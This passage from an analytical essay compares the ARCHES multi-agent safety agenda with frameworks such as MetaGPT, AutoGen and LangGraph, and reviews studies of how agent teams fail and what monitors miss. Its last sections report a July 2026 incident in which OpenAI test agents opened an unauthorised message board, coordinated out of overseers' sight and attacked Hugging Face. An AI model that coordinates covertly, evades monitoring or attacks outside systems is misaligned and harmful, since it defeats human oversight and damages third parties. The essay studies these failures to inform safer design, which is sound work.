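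They also copied only some of a company's roles. MetaGPT has a quality assurance engineer but no auditor, although Critch and Krueger had modelled one of their directions on financial auditing. An engineer who finds bugs improves the product, while an auditor mainly protects people outside the firm. Hong's team also gave every role to an agent, whereas Critch and Krueger wanted people at most levels. The common source explains the organisation chart, and incentives probably explain why it left out auditors and people.

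### Why no citation, and why no use

The builders probably did not use ARCHES without crediting it. A scientific idea can become so familiar that people stop naming its source, which the sociologist Robert Merton called obliteration by incorporation. The ARCHES proposals were unlikely to have become that familiar, since even a newsletter for safety researchers had left them out. The features most like ARCHES also have other documented origins, such as crash recovery, customers' complaints and a co-author's earlier program.

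ARCHES's audience best explains why the builders didn't cite it. The paper circulated among people who worried about extinction, and its title announced that subject. The builders did cite agendas of similar age and form when those could pass for ordinary AI research. Timing and form can't explain that difference, and incentives have little to do with it.

Citing ARCHES would probably not have changed the software, since none of the alignment works that the framework papers do cite demonstrably led to a feature. To affect the design, a research direction had to work with models that someone else had trained, be clear enough for a small team to build, and improve something that users or reviewers would notice. Most of the eight directions failed at least one of these conditions. Hierarchical reporting came closest to meeting all three, but builders could already have copied that idea from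 any large company.

The builders could confirm or refute much of this by saying whether they had heard of ARCHES before they released their software. If they hadn't, the audience explanation would hold. If some of them had read it and set it aside, they could say whether they found the directions unusable or not worth the effort.

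## Would using the agenda have made the frameworks safer?

"Safer" here can mean that agents get the ages of the club manager's members right, or that people keep control of much more powerful systems, as Critch and Krueger wanted. Researchers have mostly measured whether teams of agents complete their tasks. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 came closer to the loss of control that ARCHES was about.

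### What the frameworks already had

The table sets the eight single/multi directions against the closest features of the frameworks. None of these features demonstrably came from ARCHES.

| Direction | Closest feature | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 13. Rigorous coordination models | AutoGen lets a person supply an agent's replies, but has no theory of how a team should coordinate | Partly present |
| 14. Interpretable machine language | Agents write to each other in ordinary English | Present by independent design |
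| 15. Relationship taxonomy and detection | Logs record who wrote what, but not whether agents are competing or forming a coalition | Absent |
| 16. Interpretable hierarchical reporting | LangChain's supervisors, MetaGPT's documents | Partly present |
| 17. Hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning | AutoGen's requests for human input, LangGraph's approval step | Partly present |
| 18. Purpose inheritance | None | Absent |
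| 19. Human-compatible ethics learning | The underlying model refuses some requests, but the agents don't learn ethics from a basic principle | Absent |
| 20. Self-indication uncertainty | None | Absent |

AutoGen's human-backed agents are the closest match, because they let a person be one of the coordinating parties, which Critch and Krueger thought might be safer. But a developer can turn off human input by setting it to NEVER.

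The match with Direction 14 is more superficial. Agents write in English because language models do, so builders got readable messages without trying. Critch and Krueger proposed occasional human checks, with penalties for unreadable messages. The frameworks have no equivalent, and an application can run for months without anyone reading what its agents write.

AutoGen's group-chat manager only chooses the next speaker and passes on the reply. Unlike the "middle management" of Direction 16, it doesn't summarise the work for a person or answer questions about it. LangChain's supervisors do receive results from the agents below them, but mainly so that the system can finish its task. Direction 16 also suggests that teams of AI systems could be required to keep records of their communications, like a company's paper trail. The frameworks come closer to this, since their transcripts and checkpoints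 are such records.

Purpose inheritance is relevant even to a software library, because Critch and Krueger count the systems an AI creates as its "descendants" even when the AI is being used as somebody else's tool. In AgentVerse's recruiting step, a language model writes a list of the agents that will do the work, and by this definition those agents are its descendants. An evaluator later judges the group's results, but AgentVerse has no separate check that the agents' instructions preserve what the user wanted.

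ARCHES has no research directions for stopping a team of agents, so the builders could not have borrowed any. They capped messages and automatic replies, which was simple but worked.

### How teams of agents fail

The best-known study of these failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They collected traces, which are full records of what the agents did in each run. Experts worked through 150 traces and sorted the failures into 14 types, a scheme the team calls MAST. The experts' agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two people would agree on half the cases by guessing, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed on 94%.

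A language model then applied the scheme to a larger set of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, including ChatDev. The frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. The tasks differed between frameworks, so these rates can't be used to rank them.

Cemri and colleagues group the 14 types into system design issues, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on where AI systems need human judgment, links each group to a point at which people could check the work: the task and role descriptions, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for declaring the task complete.

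System design issues account for 44.2% of the failures. Direction 17 would help with some of these, because an agent with an incomplete instruction could ask a person to clarify it. CAMEL ruled that out by banning questions in programming tasks. But ARCHES gives no advice on writing a good role description, and many failures have more mundane causes. *MASLab* (2025), which put many multi-agent methods into one code library, examined AgentVerse running on a fairly small model, Qwen-2.5-14B. In 57% of the errors on a set of mathematics problems, and 53% on a set of general knowledge questions, the model had not kept to the required format, so the system never produced an answer. *MASLab* examined this case because it was an outlier, but found similar problems in other methods. Developers can fix a format error with a stricter parser or a better model, without an alignment agenda.

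"Inter-agent misalignment" means that the agents are out of step with each other, whether or not they are doing what a person intended. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an example from a test in which agents estimated probabilities and criticised one another's views, and the pressure to agree suppressed a minority view that was correct. Direction 13 is to develop a theory of coordination, which ought to cover such cases. The formal model that ARCHES recommends would not cover this case without changes, because it is used to find the best plan for each agent, and no good plan would have an agent drop sound evidence just because the others disagree. Direction 15 might provide a name for the relationship, but the developer would still have to work out how to protect the minority.

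The same test produced a verification failure in which several agents worked in sequence and the later ones turned thin evidence into a confident probability because none had checked whether the evidence was any good. Critch and Krueger had foreseen this danger in their reporting hierarchy but had no remedy. MetaGPT's method of running the program and reading the error message is more useful to a developer, at least for tasks where a test can be run.

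### Does a supervisor help?

Direction 16 would place AI managers between the workers and the person in charge. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested a design that partly resembles this. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, the agents reported to an orchestrator, which could check their work. In a decentralised team, the agents discussed the task among themselves. A hybrid team had both an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents.

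The experiment covered 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. Kim's team gave every design the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget, a control that CAMEL's evaluation lacked. The results depended heavily on the task, as two of the six benchmarks show.

| Design | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Independent | about 55% | 17.0% |
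| Centralised | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Decentralised | 60.9% | 33.2% |
| Hybrid | 60.4% | 34.6% |

Agents can research different parts of a financial question at the same time, but in Minecraft each step of making an object depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and made the wall. In the centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the materials and a third made the wall, although only the third agent's work was necessary. The extra messages used computation that the agents could have devoted to the task.

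Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. This sounds like a powerful argument for supervision, but the figures don't count wrong answers. They estimate how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused. A second measure does compare failures directly:

error amplification = the team's failure rate / the single agent's failure rate

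In Minecraft, the single agent failed 43.2% of the time, the centralised team 71.8% and the independent agents 83.0%, so their failure rates were about 1.7 and 1.9 times the single agent's. In financial analysis, the centralised team's ratio was about 0.6, so it made fewer errors than one agent. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 overall. A supervisor caught mistakes, but it changed the number of failed tasks much less than you would expect from the more dramatic figures.

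Unlike ARCHES, the study offers developers advice on when to use a team at all. Extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. One exception was a benchmark of office work, on which a single agent scored 62.9% and a decentralised team 66.4%. Kim's statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in performance, though it picked the best design for 87% of the combinations not used to fit it. Two of the benchmarks also used only 20 tasks per combination.

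A builder who had adopted reporting hierarchies everywhere in 2023 would probably have improved some applications and damaged others. The orchestrator in these experiments was also an AI system, so the results provide little evidence for or against Critch and Krueger's preference for people at most levels of a hierarchy. No study of these frameworks has tested that arrangement on a comparable scale.

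### What a monitor can miss

Failed runs often look normal, which weakens the assumption in Directions 14 and 16 that people can oversee a team of agents if they can read what it writes. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finish without any error signal. Language models judging why a run had failed could disagree even though they were all given the same response and the correct answer.

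*MASIF* (2026) looked for "implicit failures", faults in the agents' work that don't show up as explicit errors. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro searched 1,828 traces for them. Two people then checked a sample of 45 traces and found 21 faults that Gemini had missed, in 11 of the traces. Both people independently found only five of the 21, so human readers missed some too.

The number of faults was also a poor indicator of whether the answer was right. ChatDev got 19 of 42 test questions wrong, but the judge found only one implicit failure in all 42 runs. Magentic-One, a team of agents from Microsoft, failed 113 of 165 tasks with 383 implicit failures. A monitor has little to detect in a short run on a factual question, since a model that lacks the relevant fact can answer wrongly without doing anything odd.

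Researchers have begun to test the monitors themselves. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* describes AEGIS, which puts known errors into agents' work to test whether a diagnostic tool finds them. Such tests matter because a weak monitor may be worse than none. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that developers could use superficial monitoring to make an unreliable system look trustworthy. That study examined only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how many of the same communication faults also occur in successful runs, where they would set off false alarms.

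### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not authorised, and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI says it lets agents delegate work and talk to each other in some tests but intends to keep them apart in most.

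OpenAI's staff had some warning.

- 7 May: the incident had its origins on this day, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, as two employees later told a security conference. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, reports their account.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
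- 7 to 13 July: many of the key events took place.
- 20 July: OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack, which Hugging Face had made public four days earlier. The date comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

OpenAI therefore knew about the board at least ten days before the week when most of the damage occurred. Direction 15 is about exactly this situation, an unexpected coalition that developers need to notice in time to act. The staff did notice, but misjudged how serious it was. Better terms for the relationships between agents might have helped them, though nobody has developed such terms far enough to tell. ARCHES also warns that the people who oversee AI systems may not be vigilant enough about rare or unprecedented events, and that warning fits this case at least as well.

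The number of messages supports Critch and Krueger's case for summaries. At ten seconds each, reading 70,000 items would take 194 hours, or more than 24 working days. Critch and Krueger's questions about control also include what happens when people shut down only some of a group. In this incident, stopping the 700 attackers would have left about 500 other agents that had used the board.

The evidence has limits. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their investigation didn't cover the decision on 27 June. The public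 account of that decision depends on OpenAI.

The agents in this case were in OpenAI's own research environment and did not necessarily run on a public framework, so the case is not evidence against CAMEL, AutoGen or any other. It does show that agents can organise themselves when their developers have not given them a way to do so, which is a problem for framework builders too. AutoGen 0.4 lets a developer monitor every message that passes through its central component, but it would not show messages that agents found another way to send.

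The Cooperative AI Foundation noted that most of the dynamics in its study *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* had not yet emerged. A year later, at least one of the dangers in ARCHES, an unplanned coalition, had emerged.

### What prompted the newer safeguards

Developers added most of the frameworks' oversight features, including AutoGen's monitoring and LangGraph's approval step, for commercial reasons. Customers' complaints thus led to some of the oversight that Critch and Krueger had hoped would come from research.

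The July incident prompted a different set of measures. OpenAI says it is tightening network access, confining the programs its agents run, automating security tests and improving alerts. It is also centralizing its incident response and monitoring its models' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. Several of these measures are standard computer security. But the news site CyberScoop reported that OpenAI also concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and OpenAI's plan includes changes to how it trains models.

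In the same report, OpenAI claims that the guardrails in its products, which automatically check what its systems do, would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the company already had a suitable tool but had not used it where the incident happened, and more research would not have solved that problem. Casper and Mindermann said much the same about many recent incidents. But OpenAI made its claim with hindsight and about its own product. Detection alone might not have been enough either, since the evaluation continued after a tool raised the alarm on 27 June.

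### What a builder could have taken from ARCHES

The argument for the agenda is that it named these problems early. In 2020, when most teams of learning agents were playing simple games, Critch and Krueger wrote about unplanned coalitions, reports that sound right but aren't, and groups that go wrong even though every member does its job. Six years later, *The Ineliminable Anchor* still has to argue that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system.

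A team that took ARCHES seriously in 2023 could have made some simple changes without new research. It could have let agents send questions to the person who started the task. It could have attached her original request to every handoff, so that a later agent could see if an earlier one had dropped the cut-off date for the age groups. It could also have required human approval for risky actions by default and let developers switch it off. Each change would probably have prevented some of the failures that Cemri's team later counted, though with slower runs and more interruptions.

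That is also the main argument against the agenda's practical value. An experienced programmer could have thought of all three changes without reading research on human extinction, and ChatDev's builders did let agents ask each other for missing details. ARCHES had little to offer a builder who needed more than common sense. In Kim's experiments, a structure similar to hierarchical reporting, which sounds sensible for any large team, nearly doubled the success rate in financial analysis and halved it in Minecraft. Nothing in ARCHES would have helped a developer predict which result to expect. Critch and Krueger had not promised such guidance, since they were proposing research rather than designing products.

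For the club manager, the agenda would have made a small difference, mostly by adding questions and approvals. It might have mattered more at OpenAI, where the worry about coalitions could have led to a simple rule: if agents that should be isolated are exchanging messages, stop the evaluation until someone understands why. Under that rule, the staff on call would have stopped the evaluation on 27 June. Whether this would have prevented the attack depends on how many other test runs had access to the board.
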